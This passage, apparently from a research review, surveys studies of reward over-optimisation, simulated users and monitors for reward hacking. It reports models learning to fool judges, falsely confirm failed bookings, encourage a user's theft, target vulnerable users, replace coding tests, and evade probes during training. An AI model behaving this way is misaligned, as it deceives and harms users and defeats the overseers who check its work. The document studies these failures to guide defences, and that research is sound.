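Human evaluation has since shown the same pattern. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human raters judged that a model trained with ordinary PPO had improved by step 79 but become much worse by step 158, while its proxy reward kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' formula to methods they had not tested, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, treating GPT-4's verdicts as the ground truth.

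Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward they reached grew in line with √(ln M). They reason that choosing an answer resembles picking the largest of many draws from a bell curve, and the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws. In the idealised version, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 100 comparisons to 100 million.

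The trend held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. For a team with a fixed budget, this suggests that a few thousand more labels may matter less than stopping at the right point. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and they have not yet tested the law on human preferences.

Two other studies from 2026 test judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. Models trained with non-reasoning judges followed the usual pattern, with gold-judge scores that rose and then fell, while models trained with reasoning judges kept scoring highly. The researchers read these models' answers and found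 that the models had learned to fool the gold judge instead of helping the user. One small model also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, which preferred its creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might break down once models could manipulate the judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold score stopped tracking quality, so over-optimisation would have looked solved from the curves alone. A team using this design also has to read samples of the highest-scoring answers.

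Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ranked judges in nearly the opposite order. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set, but judges that answered directly trained the better story-writing model in seven of eight comparisons. Even for a single reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better model than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed set is a poor way to choose a judge for training, because training soon produces answers unlike those in the set.

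The two studies differ in their training methods, tasks and gold judges. Reasoning judges won in Liu and colleagues' study, where the gold judge was a reasoning model, while direct judges won in Raychev and colleagues' study, where the gold judge answered directly. In each study, the winning judges may have won partly because they resembled the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility for their own study, where all the models also come from the Qwen3 family. When they had a different, larger Qwen3 model compare the stories, it preferred those from the direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to settle the matter.

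As of late 2026, there is good evidence from both people and simulated judges that true reward can peak and then fall. It is still unclear which kind of judge best prevents the fall, since the answer may depend on the gold judge.

### How many raters, and how to combine them

Adding raters is cheap in simulation, but it helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges make the same mistakes. With n judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the equivalent number of independent judges is

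n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ).

The main panel's ten judges had a correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. If the correlation stays the same, adding judges can't raise this number above 1/0.206, or about 4.9. Three leading models from different companies were individually far more accurate, but their correlation of 0.56 made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They still had the most accurate majority vote on one of the two datasets, because greater independence didn't make up for weaker judges.

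The best voting rule depends on which judges share errors. If most judges make the same mistakes, a rule can give less weight to agreement between judges whose errors usually coincide. If the mistakes are concentrated in one small group, counting the support from outside that group works better. Hossain and colleagues found that no fixed rule was best in both cases, so they used a small set of examples with trusted labels to choose a rule. On eight new datasets, this procedure picked a plain majority vote every time, which makes it a sensible default.

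A panel of models is also a poor substitute for a varied group of people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models and rate them, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants recovered the overall ranking of the models, but on individual judgments they matched people far less well than people matched themselves. They were also more alike than the real participants and more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen.

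Newer models have the same weakness. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real individual ratings was around 0.1 for many models when they were given no examples, and at most 0.479 when they were given some. Simulated raters may therefore be good enough to compare two rules by their average result. They are much less suitable for testing a rule meant to protect a minority of raters, since the simulation may not include that minority's tastes.

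### When the judge and the judged share a bias

Simulated raters are usually language models, like the models they judge. If both have the same bias, a sandbox can reward a fault and count it as an improvement. Suppose the gold judge and the proxy both overvalue long answers. Training makes the answers longer, both scores rise, and the gap between them stays small, while real readers like the answers less. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture a mismatch between gold labels and what people want.

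*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One reason, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how much judges favour models trained on data generated by a model related to the judge. The bias averaged 19.3% when the model that generated the data was descended from the judge, 8.9% when the two belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series.

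Choosing a judge from another family therefore helps with favouritism, but it doesn't remove shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from one company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Averaging over more judges removes only the errors on which they differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

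A shared bias may leave the ranking of feedback rules intact, and AlpacaFarm's results partly support this. But this argument fails when one rule optimizes harder than another, because the rule that optimizes harder also exploits the bias more.

Researchers can measure a simulated judge's bias with a small number of human labels and correct for it. Suppose the judge prefers model A to model B on 62% of 30,000 prompts. On a smaller random sample that people also rate, the judge prefers A 60% of the time and people prefer it 52% of the time. The judge favours A by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of how often people would prefer A on the full set is 54%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a method that combines human and judge labels. Its simulation uses 10,000 comparisons with "human" preferences, which a reward model supplies,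 and 30,000 prompts with only a judge's preferences.

The correction is valid only for answers like the ones people rated, and training keeps changing the answers. A team should therefore collect human labels at several points in training and under each rule. At AlpacaFarm's price of about $300 per 1,000 human labels, rating 250 pairs at each of four checkpoints would cost about $300 per run. The human win rate at each checkpoint would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, precise enough to detect a large decline that the simulated judge missed.

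## Simulating users whose ratings the model can influence

AlpacaFarm's simulated raters apply the same standard to every answer, but a user's standard may shift during a conversation because the model's latest reply can influence the user who is about to rate it.

A model can raise a user's rating without leaving the user any better off, for example by agreeing with a bad idea, reporting a success the user can't check, or steering the user towards something that feels good now but does harm later. The reward from a fixed rater, r(x, y), depends only on the prompt x and the answer y. The reward from a user, r(x, y, s), also depends on the user's state s, which is what they believe, feel and are about to do. The answer changes s, so training can raise the reward either by improving the answer or by moving the user into a state in which they give higher ratings. It isn't possible to tell which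 happened from the reward alone. A branch of learning theory studies whole populations that shift in response to a model, whereas a sandbox simulates the shift one user at a time.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The fullest test of such a rule comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, in repeated rounds:

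1. The model replies to simulated users, once or twice per conversation.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers count the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignore the rest.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, makes the thumbs-up replies likelier and the thumbs-down replies less likely.
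5. The updated model talks to new users, and the rounds continue until ratings stop rising.

The researchers based step 3 on ratings because the simulated users were very bad at giving a thumbs up or down only occasionally when asked to do so directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the user in three of the four kinds of conversation. GPT-4o-mini played the user in the fourth, action advice, because Llama was not realistic enough there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations across 28 sub-environments, such as gambling and hotel reservations.

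| Kind of conversation | Sub-environments | What tends to earn a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | 4 | Not mentioning that the booking tool failed | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
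| Action advice | 8 | A good experience after a harmful act the user was unsure about | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | 4 | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

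Such replies appeared within a few rounds. Apart from its action advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics, the starting model had behaved well almost all the time, so small differences between mostly harmless replies must have been enough to start the process. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. It nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. A monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent could easily miss these replies.

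### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Few users of a therapy-style chatbot would reward it for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with a mixed population. Some users had backgrounds that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rated harmful support highly. The rest were described as independent and did not reward it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while behaving properly with everyone else.

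Keeping only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations may help explain how so few users could have this effect. The published algorithm ranks all the conversations in a round together and keeps 6.25% at each end. If the vulnerable users gave the most extreme ratings, their 2% of conversations could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples. Real feedback buttons may also over-represent people with strong reactions, but the degree of over-representation could be quite different.

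The model must also be able to distinguish vulnerable users from others. Suppose a harmful reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. The reply then increases the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the user's text must be more than 49 times as likely to come from a vulnerable user as from another. A background describing the user as gullible can easily be evidence that strong.

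Williams and colleagues tried other cues in populations where half the users were vulnerable. When the groups differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, the model learned to target the red group even faster than it had learned to target gullible users. When both groups opened with identical text, so that the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation, it gave harmful replies to 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others. So a cue need not be related to gullibility. But an even split makes targeting much easier, and these tests don't show whether a faint cue would be enough when only 2% of users are vulnerable.

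Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. Training on user feedback often left scores on public tests of flattery and toxicity unchanged, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. If the model misbehaves only with that 2%, a random sample of 100 real conversations contains no example 13% of the time, and a team needs about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. It is better to sample from the conversations used in training and report the harm rate for each type of user.

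### Two remedies that can backfire

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of good and bad replies. Even when these datasets made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little. The model scored better on publicly available safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safety training had worked.

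They also had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, removing conversations that scored above 2. In another version, they used the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and combining two good versions didn't reliably add their benefits. In booking assistance, the filtered model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter missed this more often.

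A made-up example shows why a fairly accurate filter can fail. Out of 1,000 conversations, 200 are harmful and have the highest ratings. The filter catches 90% of them, leaving 20 harmful ones among the remaining 820, or 2.4%. If the trainer then keeps the top sixteenth by rating, about 51 conversations, the 20 harmful ones make up 39% of the thumbs-up examples. They are also the cases the filter is worst at recognising. Wong and colleagues' coding model likewise began with the hacks their probe missed.

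### How far the authors' defence goes

Williams and colleagues accept that their users are unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always fails, and harmful actions lead to pleasant experiences. They argue that the results still matter if even a small share of real users would give this kind of feedback, because the 2% test shows that a small share can be enough to produce manipulation. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does.

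This is a good defence of the claim that the effect can occur. It is strongest for booking, where the effect doesn't depend on a vulnerable minority because no user can see whether the tool worked. There is also some evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead paid raters about factual and coding questions. The flattery that followed OpenAI's GPT-4o update is similar evidence.

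The defence is weaker for action advice, because the 2% test used only therapy talk. The authors suggest that a model could also pick out the users most likely to enjoy a harmful action, but they did not test this. More generally, their prompts determined which users a harmful reply would please, and so created the flaw that training exploited. The experiments show that training finds such a flaw when it exists, but the size of the flaw among real users is unknown.

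Tests of remedies need more realism, because their results depend on how strongly the ratings favour harm. Safety data might work better if harmful behaviour had a smaller ratings advantage. A booking tool that sometimes succeeded would also give the model an honest way to earn high ratings, which these experiments lacked. A team could vary the ratings advantage and the tool's success rate to see when each remedy starts to work.

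The experiments also provide little evidence about slow influence. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten replies, but this was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training on one or two. The simulated users could change their minds or act within a conversation, but never came back with new habits.

### Shoppers whose tastes change

Recommender simulations are better suited to studying gradual change, because the same users can return many times. For *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a simulator, RecLoop, to test whether repeatedly retraining a recommender narrows what people see. It has about 5,000 simulated shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys, each with a profile that a language model wrote from a real customer's Amazon history.

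In each cycle, the recommender shows every shopper five products, and a language model, Qwen3-8B, picks one on the shopper's behalf. The recommender then retrains on all the choices. Each shopper remembers the last five cycles, and every five cycles the language model rewrites the shopper's profile to reflect the shopper's choices. A run lasts 15 cycles. The shoppers give no explicit ratings, so their choices are the feedback.

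The researchers compared two kinds of recommender. SASRec and Mamba4Rec are traditional recommenders that score each product and show those with the highest scores. TIGER and OneRec are generative recommenders that write a product's code piece by piece, from broad group to fine detail, much as a language model writes a sentence.

All four systems concentrated exposure on fewer products. In most comparisons, each shopper's list also covered a narrower range of categories by the end. The traditional systems generally narrowed faster. For office products, Yang and colleagues measured the overlap between two shoppers' lists as the number of shared products divided by the number of different products on the two lists. After 15 cycles, the average overlap was 0.223 for SASRec, 0.138 for Mamba4Rec, 0.108 for TIGER and 0.064 for OneRec. With lists of five, 0.223 corresponds to nearly two shared products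 and 0.064 to a little over half of one.

TIGER's ten most common opening codes accounted for 27.0% of its office-product recommendations at the start and 86.6% by the end. TIGER still varied the later parts of the code, so the recommended products looked more diverse than the groups they came from.

The ranking was less consistent for toys. TIGER again had less overlap than the traditional systems, at 0.014, but OneRec finished with the most, at 0.057 compared with 0.050 for SASRec. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. They also did not calibrate the simulated shoppers against real behaviour. They present the results as comparisons under one protocol, not as estimates of how much real recommenders narrow people's choices.

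Two features of the design probably affect the results. Shoppers have to choose one of the five products, whereas a bored customer might leave, search for something else or buy nothing. The recommender and the shoppers' profiles also change together, so measuring how much of the narrowing comes from changed tastes would require another run in which the recommender retrains but the shoppers keep their original profiles and memories.

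### How closely simulated users match people

Most tests of how closely simulated users match real ones use customer service tasks. τ-bench, a common benchmark, asks an AI agent to change orders or flights under a company's rules while a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people take over the customer's role on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

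Their User-Sim Index averages six scores out of 100. Four cover behaviour: style, how users share information, how they clarify, and how they react to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the users' ratings. For each behaviour, a simulator with rate M and people with rate H get a score of

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

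The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers volunteered more details and complained less when something went wrong. They also wrote longer messages. About 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

For a feedback rule, the ratings matter more than the success rate. When GPT-5.1 rated the agent, its overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale, and its scores for how human the agent seemed were too high by 55%. Its scores for task completion were slightly too low. Because of this uneven bias, a rule could reward a pleasant manner more than completing the task.

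Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In a separate test on all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a larger gap than many comparisons of feedback rules are meant to detect.

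The study used three tasks at each of six levels of success with simulated users, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. American participants had a similar average, 45.2%, but the average gap between their success rate and the simulated one across levels was 15.1 points. For example, they succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated users never did, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users had a 60% success rate.

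Part of that gap may be chance. Each task's difficulty level came from only five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs 33% of the time. Some "impossible" tasks would therefore have looked easier if the researchers had run the same simulator again. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by basing each task's difficulty on the average across all their simulators.

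This kind of chance can't easily explain the differences between groups, because they all faced the same tasks. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often for the second group (39.4% compared with 50.6%), so a rule tuned on these simulated users could work worst for people the agent already serves badly.

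The reasons for failure also differed between conversations with simulated users and those with human users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the user was more often the cause. A developer working from simulations might keep correcting the agent's actions when the agent needed to get better at handling confused or incomplete requests.

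### When a mismatch matters

A simulated user with a narrow range of behaviour can still be good enough for some tasks. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a simulated user to train a household robot's AI model to ask questions when an instruction was unclear, such as which of two donuts to bring. A short answer like "the white one" may be all the robot needs for such a task. The model succeeded in 56.9% of these interactive tasks in simulation and 55.0% on a physical robot. The comparison is rough because the robot and the rooms changed too, and there were only 60 physical attempts across three kinds of task. Mi and colleagues also point out that real users, unlike their simulated one, may add new goals halfway through or only hint at what they want.

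Simulated users can give misleading test results even when their messages are about as long as people's. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), an AI assistant helps people in interactive worlds. Messages averaged 5.87 words for people and 7.38 for simulated users, but simulated users replied within ten time steps 79.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% for people. A rule that penalised the assistant for unanswered messages would look harmless in tests with these simulated users, but might make the assistant stop messaging real users.

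A team should therefore check the behaviour its rule depends on. If the rule scores thumbs-down ratings, the team needs to know how often people complain and about what. Word counts matter little if the rule scores whether the right object arrived.

### Training better simulated users

Better instructions are the easiest fix, but they have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits improved, but its overall index on a set of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues found that instructions to be less polite reduced the gap for some of the worst-matched groups.

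*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator on about 130,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. It can therefore supply both the user's messages and the reward, which removes the need for a separate judge and cuts the computation for a training run by more than half.

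The trained simulators wrote more like real users than prompted models of the same size, but the evidence on ratings is less clear. ChatGPT's users had seldom left ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations. In the main comparison, the largest trained simulator had a correlation of 0.45 with these inferred ratings, compared with 0.42 for the prompted version. The trained simulator was slightly worse at complaining when real users had complained. Gemini's labels also show that spontaneous feedback can be one-sided, since users criticised the assistant in 14% of turns and praised it in about 1%.

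Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, went further by using a trained simulator to train agents. They taught the simulator 13 habits of real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with all nine simulators that neither group had trained with. This is good evidence that the agents had learned more than the quirks of one simulator, but it doesn't establish that they would succeed with people.

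Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds 63.6% of the time with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading models simulate the users. With trained simulators, its success rate is within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. Zhou and colleagues found the same 63.6% rate with real users, but their agent was GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from that study, some of the gap is due to a stronger agent rather than easier users.

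A simulator also needs a good description of the user it is playing. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) revised each user's written description after comparing the simulated conversation with the real one. Ten rounds of revision raised the average fidelity score from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10. GPT-5.4 mini gave these scores and also played both the user and the assistant, though the researchers checked its judgments against human preferences. Better descriptions also made the simulated users less alike, which matters for any test of harm to a minority of users.

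These studies mostly measure how users talk, how often tasks succeed and how users rate ordinary replies, but a sandbox like that of Williams and colleagues depends on how much a lie or a flattering reply raises the rating. Logs of ordinary conversations may contain few clear examples of this effect, so a simulator can match the logs closely and still be much easier or harder to manipulate than a person.

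The booking case would allow a direct and fairly harmless check. A team could ask people to role-play a customer, show half of them an honest report that the booking failed and the other half a false confirmation, and collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down before revealing the truth. The simulated users would rate the same replies for comparison. With 200 people per half, the margin of error on the difference in thumbs-up rates would be at most about 10 percentage points.

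## Training in environments with a known flaw in the reward

With simulated raters and users, researchers can never be sure that a person would have given the same score. They can reduce this doubt by choosing a task where they can reliably tell when a model cheats, and then building a flaw into the task's scoring. They train a real model on the task and compare rules meant to stop it from exploiting the flaw.

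When a developer knows about a flaw in the reward, fixing it is often the right response. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave finished models multi-step data tasks with shortcuts, such as a stray file containing the answers. Closing the shortcuts cut the rate of exploits by 87.7% without lowering the success rate. But a flaw planted to test a feedback rule stands in for flaws that developers haven't found yet, so a fair test can't let the rule use any knowledge of the planted flaw.

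Wong and colleagues mostly avoided using knowledge of the flaw. They gave their judge, a large language model, instructions that described reward hacking in general without mentioning the flaw. They trained their main probes on unrelated examples of deception, flattery or invented facts. But to set some of the thresholds at which a monitor flags an answer, they used labelled examples of the actual hacks, which a developer facing an unknown flaw would not have.

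### Three tasks and their flaws

| Task | Intended behaviour | Flaw | How the researchers detect an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write a program that passes the tests | The model can replace the tests with its own | They run the original tests |
| Medical chat | Give the same advice as a physician, for a reward of 1.0 | A wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5 | A language model compares the answer with the physician's advice and the patient's suggestion |
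| Biographies | Write an accurate, detailed and readable paragraph | Detail counts double | Language models extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia |

Only the coding task has an exact label. In the medical task, people agreed with the language model's verdict on 96% of 50 sampled answers. In the biography task, they agreed with 88.5% of the model's verdicts on individual claims.

In the medical task, each patient's message ends with a leading question, which suggests a correct diagnosis half the time and an incorrect one otherwise. Although a correct answer always earns more than flattery, a model that always agreed with the patient could average 0.75, earning 1.0 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest. A model that ignored the suggestions would have to be right 75% of the time to match that, and Qwen3-4B started at about 25% on these questions.

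The flaw in the biography environment, a doubled weight on detail, resembles an ordinary design mistake. With equal weights, the model wrote rather short biographies, so a developer might well decide to reward detail more. The detail score counts checkable claims, up to 15, whether or not they are true. During training with the doubled weight and no monitor, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 23% to 11%. Training with equal weights raised that share to 49%.

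Wong and colleagues' overall performance measure for biographies did not reflect the damage. It adds the scores for accuracy, detail and quality with equal weights, and it rose from 0.96 to 1.46 in the unmonitored runs. A team that reported only this total would have concluded that training had improved the biographies.

For each task, the researchers compared their monitors with the three baselines described earlier, using ten seeds for every kind of training run.

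### When hacking pays

A short calculation shows when a penalty makes honest work the better choice. In the coding task, a correct program and a successful hack both earn 3.5, a program that merely compiles earns 0.5, and a flag from the monitor costs 3. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time about both hacks and honest answers, and the model solves 35% of the problems it attempts honestly, which was roughly the rate when hacking took off. The average rewards are:

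- Hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- Trying honestly: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The last term in the second line is the cost of false alarms. With accuracy *a* and solve rate *s*, hacking earns 3.5 − 3a and trying earns 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a). The two are equal when

a = 1 − s/2.

At a solve rate of 35%, the break-even accuracy is 82.5%. A less accurate monitor leaves hacking more profitable than honest work.

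| Solve rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 35% | 82.5% |
| 49% | 75.5% |

The model's initial solve rate was 20% on the standard problems and 49% on the easiest set, so the same monitor could be too weak for one set and good enough for the other.

Real monitors rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. If a monitor flags a share *r* of hacks and a share *f* of honest answers, and a flag costs *P*, honest work pays better when

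P × (r − f) > 3 × (1 − s).

At a solve rate of 35%, the right-hand side is 1.95, so a penalty of 1.5 can't make honest work earn more reward than hacking, even with a perfect monitor. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6, and the penalty of 1.5 did not reduce hacking.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. On a test set of coding answers, the main judge was 85.7% accurate, above the break-even point of 82.5%. But it caught only 67.3% of the hacks and flagged 3.5% of the honest answers, so with a penalty of 3, the left-hand side of the formula is 1.91, just short of the 1.95 needed. The main probe caught 51% of the hacks and flagged 9.6% of the honest answers, which gives 1.24.

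These averages don't show differences between problems, which matter because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem. On a problem that the model never solves, an honest attempt gets a reward of at most 0.5. With a penalty of 3, a hack also gets 0.5 if the monitor always catches it, and more if the monitor sometimes misses it. Training can therefore keep rewarding hacks on some problems even when honest attempts get higher rewards on average across all problems.

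The calculation also assumes that the monitor's error rates stay fixed, but models can learn to avoid detection during training, so a monitor's accuracy beforehand is a poor guide to how well it will work. Two of the judges had almost the same accuracy before training, 85.7% for Qwen3 235B and 85.2% for GLM 5.1, but the models trained under them solved 12.7% and 19.4% of the test problems, respectively.

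### Penalizing flagged answers or dropping them

A made-up group of 16 answers to one problem shows how penalizing flagged answers differs from dropping them. One is correct, eleven compile but are wrong, and four are hacks. The monitor flags all four hacks and nothing else. The table gives the advantage of each kind of answer, calculated as in GRPO. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

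| Rule | Correct | Wrong | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +1.48 | −0.67 | +1.48 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | +2.71 | −0.63 | +1.04 |
| Penalty of 3 | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Penalty of 6 | +2.25 | +0.36 | −1.54 |
| Dropping | +3.32 | −0.30 | None |

The light penalty still reinforces hacking. The heavy penalty suppresses hacking most, but it also lowers the group's average reward so much that wrong programs get a positive advantage. This helps explain why some runs under the heaviest penalty ended up producing only wrong answers. In that version, the penalty also grew with how suspicious the monitor rated an answer, so even honest answers rated mildly suspicious lost reward. Wong and colleagues counted only 12 such collapses in 670 training runs, two of them with a different reward and no monitor penalty.

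Across the settings tested, monitors suppressed hacking better when they made up a larger part of the reward (the correlation between the monitor's part of the reward and the share of failed runs was −0.65). But a larger part also gave the model a stronger incentive to satisfy the monitor instead of solving the problem.

Dropping flagged answers from the update removes most of the incentive to evade the monitor. With a probe as the monitor, the model no longer learned to change its internal activity in response, though it still exploited the flaw in the reward in some runs. With a language-model judge, dropping flagged answers worked no better than penalizing them.

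Even when the researchers used the ground truth to drop every hack from the training data, 4 of 10 runs ended in hacking. Their label counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its program was wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but had a correct program stayed in the data and earned the full reward, so nothing discouraged replacing the tests and the behavior spread. A team that drops answers therefore needs a label that covers the behavior behind a hack as well as the hacks that succeed.

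When the monitor is a probe, Wong and colleagues recommend setting a low threshold for flagging and dropping the flagged data, even though dropping it leaves less to train on.

A probe trained on the model's own hacks worked better. The researchers collected answers from three unmonitored runs, trained the probe on them, and used it in new runs on a medium-difficulty problem set. It suppressed hacking well, and none of the runs that repeated the original three seeds ended in hacking. But to build such a probe, a developer must first let the model hack and recognise the hacks, which is impossible if nobody has noticed the flaw.

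### Making honest work pay

Easier problems raise the reward for honest work without relying on a monitor. They cut the share of unmonitored coding runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%, and they also helped when a probe or a judge was in place. Models trained on the easiest set solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems than those trained on the hardest, so the easier training did not reduce their skill.

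Wu and Tang found a similar pattern in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, using the same rewards of 0.5 and 3. For about ten steps, both models often tried to rewrite the tests but failed. They then turned to honest solutions, which seldom worked on medium and hard problems. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. This happened in all five seeds for each model. On an easier mix of problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, still did.

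Easier problems differ from hard ones in more than their solve rate, so this comparison alone can't show that the honest reward is the cause. Wu and Tang therefore ran another experiment in which they kept the problems the same and limited how many correct answers could influence each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. Lower limits made both models start hacking sooner. This is good evidence that scarce honest reward leads to hacking, at least in small models with an easy exploit.

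Finished models also tend to hack more when honest work is harder, as Roth and colleagues found in text games. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to build statistical models from artificial data containing shortcuts. The agents hacked in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data but 47.9% of runs with 100,000, probably because a larger dataset makes the genuine pattern easier to find. Hacking did not decline in one of the three tasks, where the shortcut may have remained the easiest way to a high score.

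### From code to medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues worked out their recommendations on the coding task and then applied them to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When they used probes, they dropped flagged answers instead of penalizing them.

| Task and monitor | Change in hacking with the original design | Change with the improved design |
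|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

The changes are relative to training with the flaw and no monitor. In medical chat, both improved monitors brought flattery down to the rate in models trained without the flaw. Medical accuracy did not fall with the judge, but it fell by 1.2 points with the probe.

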